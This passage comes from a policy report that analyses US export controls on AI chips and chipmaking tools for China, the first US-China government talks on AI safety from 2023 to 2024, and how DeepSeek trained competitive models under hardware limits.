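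The limits left so little room that Nvidia cut down an expensive chip to sell something slower than the A30, one of its older, cheaper products. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* pointed out that the A30 does more 16-bit operations per second than the H20. Its 165 trillion operations give it a TPP of 2,640, which would have put it in the expedited group. The same article compares the H20's 148 trillion 16-bit operations with 1,979 trillion for the H100, but the H100 figure assumes the chip can skip zeros. On BIS's measure, the H100 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20.

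The gap matters most in training. A training run processes thousands of tokens (words or word fragments) at a time, so a chip uses each part of the model it loads from memory many times before loading more. Its speed then depends mainly on how fast it calculates, and a developer would need almost seven H20s to match one H100. At the H20's reported price of $12,000 to $13,000, those chips would cost more than $80,000, not including the additional servers and electricity.

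Serving a model to users is different because the model generates its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads the active parameters from memory but does comparatively little calculation with them. The 2023 limits did not cover memory speed or link speed. Nvidia's H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory that transfers 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and about 3.4 terabytes per second for the H100. Nvidia also restored the H100's link speed of 900 gigabytes per second.

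Reading all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model once, at one byte each, takes about 17.5 milliseconds on an H20 and 20.6 on an H100. That limits a single user to about 57 tokens per second on the H20 and 49 on the H100. SemiAnalysis put the H20's advantage in running language models at more than 20 percent. The advantage shrinks when a server handles many users together, because each reading of the parameters then serves many requests and calculation speed matters more. The H100 is also much faster at processing long prompts.

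The 2023 rule therefore restricted China's training of AI models much more than its use of them. That was a reasonable priority if the largest risk came from whoever trained the most powerful model. It became less reasonable in late 2024, when developers began releasing models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer and so need far more computing power to run.

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate the effect of the stricter thresholds by comparing the best chip available in the United States in 2025 with the best one Nvidia could export. The US chip would have had 3.54 times the TPP of the H800, which would still have been legal to export under the 2022 test. It had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, the best chip allowed under the 2023 thresholds, but only 5.16 times the TPP per dollar. These figures leave out memory, so they measure the disadvantage in training better than the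 disadvantage in serving users.

### The Dutch and Japanese equipment controls

The United States needed its allies' help to restrict chipmaking machines as well as chips. The October 2022 rule applied immediately to American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, but ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron and Nikon in Japan could keep selling many comparable or complementary machines. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international body for coordinating such controls, decides by consensus and includes Russia, so Washington negotiated directly with the Dutch and Japanese governments. Both reportedly agreed in January 2023 to adopt their own controls.

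Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023 and covered 23 types of equipment, including tools for cleaning, film deposition, etching and lithography. The Dutch controls took effect on 1 September and required licences to export ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, which print through a thin layer of water to produce finer patterns. Immersion machines are a generation older than EUV, but a foundry can use them to make 7-nanometre chips by printing a layer in several passes. ASML had licences to keep shipping some of these machines until the end of 2023, but the Dutch government partly revoked one licence shortly before it expired.

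The first Dutch rule also left out ASML's 1970i and 1980i, older machines that a foundry could still use for 7-nanometre production. In October 2023 Washington claimed authority over their sale to advanced Chinese fabs, although they come from the Netherlands. The Dutch government took over licensing them in September 2024, almost two years after the original American rule.

When some companies asked for more time to adjust to the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire important chipmaking equipment. The allied controls gave those buyers between nine months and two years to do so. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, and reached 49 percent in early 2024. According to SEMI, spending on chipmaking equipment in China rose from about $28 billion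 in 2022 to nearly $50 billion in 2024.

Not all of this was stockpiling. ASML said it was filling old Chinese orders while customers elsewhere delayed theirs, and much of the equipment went to factories that make older chips. But a company that expects to lose access to a machine has good reason to buy it early, and lithography machines remain useful for many years. The delays in applying the controls therefore weakened them long after they took effect.

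### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020, but in October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC notified the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order appeared to match the die. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

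The episode exposed a weakness in the rules for foundries. A foundry receives a file describing a chip's physical layout, but CSET explains that foundries had no technology for checking these files against the TPP and density limits and relied mainly on what customers told them. The October 2023 rule had required foundries to investigate any design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. CSET thought this would probably make evasion significantly more difficult, but the Huawei case suggests that the requirement was not enough when a customer was willing to hide the real buyer.

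Gregory Allen, a former director of AI strategy at the Pentagon, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had received all of them. His figure came from unnamed government officials. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, combines two dies, so 2 million would be enough for 1 million processors. Allen's industry sources told him that about 75 percent survived packaging, which reduces the total to about 750,000.

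An Ascend 910C has roughly 80 percent of an H100's 16-bit performance on paper, so 750,000 of them would equal about 600,000 H100s in processing performance. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that Nvidia was on course to sell more than 1 million H20s in China that year. A million H20s equal only about 150,000 H100s in processing performance, though they would have more total memory bandwidth than a million H100s. If Allen's figure is right, one disguised customer may have brought China about four times as much potential training capacity as a year of legal H20 sales. Huawei still had to obtain enough memory to finish the processors, and its software was less mature than Nvidia's.

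In November 2024 BIS ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List. In April 2025 news outlets reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, since the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions.

The lasting change was a new rule for foundries, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published on 16 January 2025. A foundry had to presume that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below was a restricted AI chip. It could set the presumption aside if an approved designer vouched for the chip, or if an approved packaging company confirmed that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The decision therefore no longer rested with an unknown customer.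 The rule came too late to affect the dies Huawei already had.

### Memory and the rule of December 2024

Huawei's dies also needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and for most of 2024 no US rule stopped a Chinese company from buying HBM separately. By August, news agencies were reporting that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's HBM because they expected restrictions.

Those restrictions came on 2 December 2024. BIS again used a density measure, dividing a memory stack's data transfer rate by its area, and required a licence above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Del Sozzo and colleagues read the limit as generally allowing exports of HBM2, a standard about eight years old, and restricting HBM2E and everything newer. The foreign direct product rule extended the control to memory from South Korea, the main source.

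The memory limit did not apply to HBM already packaged with a processor. Nvidia could still sell the H20 with 96 gigabytes of restricted-grade memory, while Samsung needed a licence to sell the same kind of memory to Huawei. The rule therefore targeted Chinese production of AI chips and left Chinese purchases of American ones largely unchanged. Its effect depended on how long Huawei's stockpile lasted, so it could do little to reduce output in 2024.

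The same package added 140 organisations, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List. They included the toolmakers Naura and Piotech and the Shanghai subsidiary of ACM Research. Earlier equipment controls had concentrated on factories that make advanced chips. Chinese tools often contain foreign parts, so by listing toolmakers, BIS also tried to stop China from building replacements for the machines it could no longer buy. BIS added controls on 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. The Netherlands and Japan were exempt from a new foreign direct product rule for equipment because they had their own controls.

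BIS was responding to growth among Chinese equipment suppliers that its earlier controls had encouraged. According to CSIS, they had about 10 to 15 percent of the domestic market before the controls tightened and 25 percent by 2024. Their share rose to 35 percent in 2025, after the December rule, though CSIS thinks that many of the gains were in tools for older chips. American toolmakers told CSIS that their Chinese sales were still rising but would have risen much faster if Chinese chipmakers had not been designing out US equipment.

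### What China had by the end of 2024

In 2022, Jake Sullivan wanted the United States to have the largest possible lead, but SMIC had already passed the October rule's limit of 16 and 14 nanometres for logic chips. That July, TechInsights had reported finding a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a cryptocurrency-mining machine. That chip was small and simple, but the processor in Huawei's August 2023 phone was much more complex, and SMIC made enough of them for millions of phones.

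The phone embarrassed US officials, particularly because Huawei released it while Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was visiting China. But it was poor evidence that the 2022 rule had failed, because SMIC had developed the process before the rule existed and probably used machines it already owned. SMIC's progress after 2023 is a better test. Huawei's next flagship phone, released in November 2024, still had a 7-nanometre processor, while TSMC had been mass-producing at 3 nanometres for almost two years. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40 percent of the AI dies SMIC made for Huawei worked, up from about 20 percent a year earlier. That was still low for a process TSMC had introduced in 2018. The controls on machines, above all the denial of EUV, had kept China at 7 nanometres but had not stopped it from improving its yields.

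The limits on chip sales had a weaker effect. Nvidia reported revenue from China, including Hong Kong, of $7.1 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2022 and $5.8 billion in the next. Revenue then rose to $10.3 billion, and to $17.1 billion in the year that ended in January 2025, more than twice the total from before the controls. These totals include gaming products and some chips that customers may have sent elsewhere. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26 to 13 percent over the same three years because sales in the rest of the world grew much faster. Chinese companies were getting more chips than before, but they were falling further behind their American competitors in what they could buy.

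Raimondo had warned designers in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a new limit in a way that let China do AI, she would control it the next day. Her department nevertheless did not restrict the H20 for the rest of the Biden administration. It is unclear how much of this was deliberate. Officials may have accepted a chip that was poor for training to keep Chinese buyers dependent on Nvidia, or they may simply have been slower to write rules than designers were to modify chips. Either way, the controls were much looser in practice than Sullivan's stated aim.

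The chip limits still affected some Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company had never been short of money and that its real problem was the bans on advanced chips (Egan 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*). DeepSeek was one of the Chinese labs best able to use weaker hardware efficiently, so his complaint suggests that the limits slowed at least some training even while total sales were rising.

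By December 2024 Raimondo had lowered her expectations, telling the Wall Street Journal that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and that investment in American innovation mattered more than export controls. The period gives even less reason to think that controls win concessions from Beijing. It responded to the allied equipment controls by requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, and to the December 2024 rule by banning sales of both metals to the United States.

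## 2023 and 2024: the first US-China talks on AI safety

While BIS was tightening the chip limits, the US and Chinese governments opened their first official talks on AI safety, which means preventing serious harm from people misusing advanced AI or losing control of it. The US wanted China's cooperation on these dangers while withholding the chips China wanted. The talks are evidence about whether the US can win concessions from China, but not about whether it can slow Chinese AI.

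### Bletchley Park and Woodside

The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. China, 27 other countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but the declaration was not legally binding and left each country free to write its own rules.

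The summit opened 15 days after BIS published its stricter chip limits. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, nevertheless offered to help build an international governance framework, according to Reuters' *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). He also told delegates that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, interpreted this remark as a reference to the chip controls.

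*Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023) quotes two researchers, Drexel and Robert Trager of Oxford University. Drexel thought cooperation unlikely because Washington had declared "something close to economic war" on Chinese AI. But he also suggested that if the controls convinced China's leaders that they could not keep pace, Beijing might push for strict international safety rules to slow American developers. Trager argued that rivals can cooperate on a common interest without improving their overall relations, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

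Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023 and accepted a proposal for government talks on AI risk. In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China*, Sullivan recalls preparing the proposal with his Chinese counterpart. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) described the agreement in one sentence, about addressing the risks of advanced AI and improving its safety. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) listed the AI talks alongside cooperation against drugs and did not mention risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) judged the result modest and the Chinese wording vaguer than the American.

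Xi complained at the same meeting that export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's interests. He asked Biden to lift the sanctions and stop arming Taiwan. Biden said he would keep restricting advanced technology on security grounds. Neither government described the AI talks as conditional on concessions from the other.

### The Geneva meeting

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. A US official said beforehand that Washington would not negotiate over its technology protection policies, according to the South China Morning Post (2024). Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported that the United States wanted China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons.

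Four people who attended the meeting described it to the Los Angeles Times, which published its account about two years after the talks and did not name them. According to the newspaper, the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials dismissed their concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back. The account largely reflects the American side.

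Chinese sources confirm that the controls came up, though they describe a calmer meeting. According to the Foreign Ministry's summary, translated by the China technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, Chinese officials explained how they managed AI risks, asked for the United Nations to lead AI governance and expressed a "stern stance" on American restrictions. Both sides recognised that AI brought both risks and opportunities. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) adds that the Chinese delegates tried to reverse the tightening of US limits and proposed joint AI research projects.

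*Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (Watson, 2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and reported that the United States had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. It did not mention the dispute over chips. In the Chinese press, the Global Times' *US needs to abandon hypocrisy in AI cooperation with China* (2024) attacked Washington, while China Daily's *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) presented the meeting as a positive sign.

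A Geopolitechs commentary called Geneva a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", but said it was a success that the two governments had sat down calmly at all. Its author had attended several unofficial discussions in the preceding months. American experts there mainly asked whether China took catastrophic risks seriously. Most Chinese experts were more concerned with China's right to develop AI and how far American controls would extend. Some thought China was already ahead in regulating AI, because its companies had to meet legal requirements on safety evaluation and training data while Congress had passed no comparable law. The author concluded that Chinese officials and companies had little confidence that Washington was willing or able to regulate American developers.

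Chinese officials clearly raised the export controls, but it is harder to tell whether the controls caused the meeting to fail. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the Americans brought technical experts, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame this mismatch for the discussion drifting into politics and trade.

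The mismatch was only partial, because the Chinese delegation included the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. But Beijing chose its Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania to lead the delegation. Geopolitechs points out that the ministry's arms control department normally handles negotiations on global AI governance. Beijing apparently regarded the meeting as part of its wider relationship with Washington, so its choice of delegates probably reflected its priorities rather than being an accident that derailed the talks.

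Sullivan gave the Los Angeles Times a broader explanation, saying that Beijing naturally regards any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". That suspicion would apply to nuclear arms control as well as AI, so it may not have begun with the chip controls. But the controls are very unlikely to have reduced it, since Sullivan himself had announced in 2022 that the United States wanted the largest possible lead.

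He also thought the risk of humans losing control of AI seemed abstract to Chinese officials, because China was focused on applying AI across its economy. If so, they would have shown little enthusiasm in Geneva even without US export controls. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was as uninterested in the most advanced AI, or as unaware of its risks, as it claimed. He notes that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely.

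Washington did not test in Geneva what Beijing would concede in return for chips, because it had already decided not to trade away its export controls. Singer refers to the 2024 rejection of a "chips for safety" deal, under which Washington would have eased the controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. He thinks such a deal would be a mistake. The controls still gave Beijing something to ask for, and perhaps a reason to attend.

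### The UN resolutions and the Lima understanding

The two governments still cooperated on nonbinding statements. Each co-sponsored the other's AI resolution at the UN General Assembly, which adopted the American text, on safe and trustworthy AI, in March 2024 and the Chinese text, on helping developing countries build AI capacity, on 1 July. The United States backed the Chinese resolution just seven weeks after the disappointing talks in Geneva.

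On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for prudence in developing military AI. Sullivan had suggested requiring "a human in the loop" for nuclear weapons in June 2023, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) writes that the joint statement took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials distrusted American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow.

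In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter noted that China had refused to sign a similar text in Seoul only a couple of months earlier. Sullivan would not explain why Beijing had changed its position. He did not think anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons, but he saw a long-term danger if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could agree on almost nothing in either field.

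China probably did not give up anything it wanted. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government already favoured human control for its own reasons and that they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Liang (2024) reports in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* that Biden had restated the American commitment to human control only weeks earlier. The presidents also did not announce a way to verify compliance.

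Beijing was slower to publicise the rest of the AI discussion. The first Chinese summary, reproduced in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, included the nuclear statement but left out the passages on the risks of AI and on its military use. The Chinese Foreign Ministry added them in a longer summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

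At the same meeting, Xi attacked the export controls, saying that "small yard, high fences" was not a policy a major country should pursue (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024). The phrase was the Biden administration's description of strict controls on a small number of technologies. Biden defended the policy, and the nuclear statement still went ahead. The dispute over chips therefore did not prevent all agreement on AI, but this agreement required no inspections and put no limits on Chinese developers. The suspicion that Sullivan described might have hindered a more demanding one.

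### Unofficial dialogues

Scientists and former officials could discuss AI risks without committing their governments. In October 2023 a group including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of computing's Turing Award, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety near Oxford. They met again in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed red lines for AI development, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Another meeting followed in Venice that September.

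Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Chinese academics also joined a public appeal on the risks of advanced AI. Drexel told Henshall and Gordon that this was unusual because the Chinese authorities rarely welcome petitions, and he suspected that the academics had cleared it with officials. If he was right, officials had some interest in the subject, or at least wanted to appear interested. Drexel also thought safety discussions might simply buy China time to develop its own AI.

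Other unofficial meetings dealt with military AI. An official told DefenseScoop (2024) that the Chinese participants in one series had come to realise they could not discuss only principles. According to China-US Focus, such expert exchanges had clarified terms, reviewed cases and simulated conflicts involving AI. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says that Brookings' long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing continued through periods of tension because both sides saw a risk of unintended escalation. Brookings helped run those meetings and so has an interest in presenting them favourably, but their survival suggests that the controls left these channels open.

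### The timing of controls and talks

If new chip controls regularly stopped diplomacy, talks should have stalled soon after each one. The dates show no such pattern.

| Period | US measures | Contacts between the governments |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Letters requiring licences to sell Nvidia's and AMD's best AI chips to China, late August | China suspends military talks, early August, after Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House, visits Taiwan |
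| October to November 2022 | First general rule restricting AI chip sales to China, 7 October | Biden and Xi meet in Bali, 14 November |
| October to November 2023 | Stricter chip limits, 17 October | Bletchley summit, 1 November; Woodside meeting, 15 November |
| May 2024 | Commerce Department revokes some licences for sales to Huawei, 7 May; Biden announces higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and chips, 14 May | Geneva talks, 14 May |
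| July 2024 | No major new chip rule | US co-sponsors China's UN resolution, 1 July; China suspends arms control talks, 17 July |
| November to December 2024 | Order restricting TSMC's shipments, November; controls on memory and equipment, 2 December | Lima understanding, 16 November |

China's clearest suspensions of talks followed disputes over Taiwan. Beijing cut off military talks about three weeks before Washington first restricted AI chip sales to China, and the two presidents agreed at Woodside to resume them, after BIS had tightened the limits. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on arms control and nuclear proliferation, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, but it agreed to the nuclear statement in Lima four months later. The Chinese balloon that the US military shot down in February 2023 caused another period of tension unrelated to chips.

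The dates cannot settle the question, however. Woodside and Lima both coincided with annual Asia-Pacific summits, which partly explains the agreements' timing. The controls could also have eroded trust gradually, without an obvious break after any one rule. A week after Geneva, RSIS (2024), a Singapore research school, warned that the controls would probably remain a sore point in future talks. ICAS (2024), a Washington institute that studies US-China relations, predicted that the US would widen them before the end of the year. Chinese officials therefore had little reason to expect that safety talks would lead the US to ease the controls.

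Geopolitechs had expected a second round of official AI talks, and the US cyberspace ambassador, Nathaniel Fick, said in June 2024 that Washington wanted the dialogue to continue. No second round took place before Biden left office. Frustration over chips may have contributed, but the US election also made it uncertain whether the next administration would honour any agreement. The United States and other governments also left China out of the international network of AI safety institutes they launched in November 2024.

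Sullivan argues in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) that intense competition requires intense diplomacy, and that limiting the controls to a few technologies signalled enough restraint to keep China's retaliation manageable. He was defending a policy he had helped design, but the meetings at Woodside and Lima support his claim that controls and diplomacy could proceed together. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the AI dialogue. The team took a more laissez-faire view of AI and did not seem particularly interested, and the official talks lapsed until 2026.

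## Early 2025: DeepSeek, Zhipu and the dispute over the controls

While the Biden administration was issuing its last chip rules, DeepSeek released two models that made many people doubt whether the controls worked. V3, a general language model, came out in December 2024, and R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, followed on 20 January 2025. In the same weeks, BIS put another Chinese developer, Zhipu, on the Entity List and published worldwide limits on AI chip exports. The Trump administration announced in May that it would drop those limits. Nearly all of this is evidence about US power to slow Chinese AI.

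### Two models trained on few chips

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best American models of 2024. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding, four months after OpenAI first showed a model of that kind. DeepSeek let anyone download both V3 and R1. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17 percent, a loss of almost $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether developers would need so many chips.

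The low cost drew the most attention. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia had designed for China. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) counts the work in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) and assumes a rental price of $2 for each:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
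| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training (for example, to follow instructions) | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

All of this would have occupied the cluster for about 57 days. But the cost figure leaves out salaries, DeepSeek's earlier research, and its experiments with designs, algorithms and data. The rental price is also notional, because DeepSeek used its own cluster. Its 2,048 H800s would have cost about $60 million to buy at roughly $30,000 each. Outside estimates of V3's full cost run from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

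The $294,000 in that headline was also calculated from GPU-hours. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that 512 H800s ran for about 198 hours to train an experimental version and 80 hours to train R1 itself, and that preparing data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, again priced at $2 each. R1 started from V3, so anyone repeating the work from scratch would also have to pay to train V3.

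DeepSeek also had far more hardware than its final training runs used. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund last valued at $8 billion, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. Fortune (2025) reported that High-Flyer began building Nvidia systems in 2019 and became one of the few Chinese companies with more than 10,000 high-end chips before Washington restricted them. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including H20s.

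### How DeepSeek eased the hardware limits

In a conventional language model, every token passes through every parameter. V3 is a mixture of experts. In most of its layers, a small router picks eight of 256 separate blocks, called experts, for each token, and one further expert processes every token. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), puts the computation needed for training at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a conventional model with fewer parameters. If the router kept choosing the same experts, the chips holding the others would sit idle. DeepSeek prevented this by making overloaded experts slightly less likely to be chosen after each training step.

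DeepSeek also reduced V3's memory use. While a model writes, it keeps a record of every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again. This record grows with the length of the text and can fill a chip's memory. V3 compresses the record for each token into one short list of numbers, from which it reconstructs what it needs. The compressed record takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, V3's maximum, the record takes up about 9 gigabytes of an 80-gigabyte chip, compared with 66 for Llama.

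DeepSeek also did most of the calculations in V3's training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which halves the memory needed to store them and in theory doubles the speed. But 8-bit numbers cover a small range, so scaling a set of values to fit one unusually large value can erase the detail in the others. DeepSeek scaled values in small groups, typically of 128, so that an outlier affected only its own group. It also found that the H800 rounded too heavily when adding up long series of 8-bit products, so it moved the partial sums to a more precise part of the chip at short intervals. It kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit version's.

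The slow links were harder to avoid, because a mixture of experts constantly sends tokens from chip to chip. Without changes, V3 would have spent about as much time moving data as calculating. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, splits the work into small batches and feeds them through the model from both ends, so that one batch's data travels while the chips calculate on another. DeepSeek also spread the experts over eight servers and allowed each token to visit at most four. A token crossed the network once per server, and the faster links inside the server then passed it on. Managing this traffic took up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units. DeepSeek avoided the common method of splitting single calculations across chips, because that method relies heavily on the links Nvidia had slowed.

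These techniques suited the H800, which kept the H100's full speed in 8-bit calculations. They had also developed more gradually than the market's reaction implied. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces mixtures of experts to a 2020 Google translation model and the French model Mixtral of January 2024.

### Did the controls fail?

Many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed, because DeepSeek had nearly matched the best American models using chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US rules. Some argued that the controls had even strengthened China, because the chip shortage had forced its engineers to become more efficient.

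Zhao and colleagues support part of this by describing several design choices as responses to the H800's slow links. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence beyond DeepSeek. It counts how often developers copied public language-model code for their own use around major US policy events. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards compressing models and running them efficiently. The paper presents these as associations. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the October 2022 rule, and Chinese developers, who had no official access to it, had reasons apart from the controls to want open models.

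Defenders of the controls answered that V3 was a product of the loophole. BIS didn't restrict the H800 until October 2023, and Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered the chips used for R1 before then, according to The Decoder. On that account, V3 and R1 show what a good team could do with chips Washington had allowed it to buy. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek also had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the controls began, while Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to CTV News. If the officials were right, the controls were poorly enforced, but the idea of restricting chips was not at fault.

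They also pointed out that efficiency helps whoever has the most chips. If a new method halves the computation needed for a model, a lab with ten times as many chips still has ten times the effective capacity. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports the controls, argued in January 2025 that V3's cost was roughly in line with the industry's usual rate of improvement. The argument about chips assumes that extra computation keeps producing better models. It is weaker if a cheap model is already good enough for what its users want, such as writing software or planning a cyberattack. But DeepSeek published its methods and most American labs did not, so American developers could use DeepSeek's efficiency gains while keeping their own private.

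DeepSeek provided the best evidence that the controls were slowing it. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already named the chip bans, rather than money, as his main problem. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but they installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". The design suggests that DeepSeek wanted a cluster about eight times as large, though nobody knows what it would have trained on it.

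### DeepSeek's later hardware

DeepSeek's delay in releasing R1's successor and its difficulty training on Chinese chips suggest that the controls had some effect. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train the model on Huawei's Ascend processors, with official encouragement and a team of Huawei engineers on site, but had not completed a successful run. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable hardware, slow links between chips and immature software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference, and the model missed its planned May release.

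DeepSeek's next major generation, V4, came in 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) estimates that its reasoning trails the best American models by about three to six months. When processing a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much computation per token as DeepSeek's previous model and 10 percent as much memory to store its record of the text. These results support the view that a shortage of chips has made the company inventive.

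V4's size is more consistent with a company short of chips. The computation in a training run is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and V4-Pro, which has more active parameters, on 33 trillion. The main training run for V4-Pro therefore took about three times as much computation as V3's had more than a year earlier. Epoch AI had estimated that leading developers were increasing their training computation four or five times a year. Even DeepSeek's slower growth may have depended on banned hardware. A senior US official told Reuters in February 2026 that the company had trained its upcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it could not legally buy.

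Huawei's chips have since been used for some training, though of the easier kind. In June 2026 a Huawei-led team claimed to have post-trained V4-Pro on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, attributes the claim to the Shenzhen government. Post-training accounted for less than 0.2 percent of V3's GPU-hours, so the claim is weak evidence that the same chips could handle a main training run. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported at the time that Chinese chipmakers still struggled with training.

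On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of much of the software it uses to run its models efficiently. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, say the companies work together because Huawei has no leading AI lab to prove its chips and DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites industry sources as saying that DeepSeek plans to train its next model on Ascend hardware. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, reports that the chip is the Ascend 950.

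DeepSeek's record so far is more consistent with the controls having slowed the company than with their having failed, although they did not stop it from building strong models. A successful V5 trained entirely on Huawei chips would be the first serious evidence that DeepSeek could do without American hardware, and it would come several years after the controls began.

### Zhipu after the Entity List

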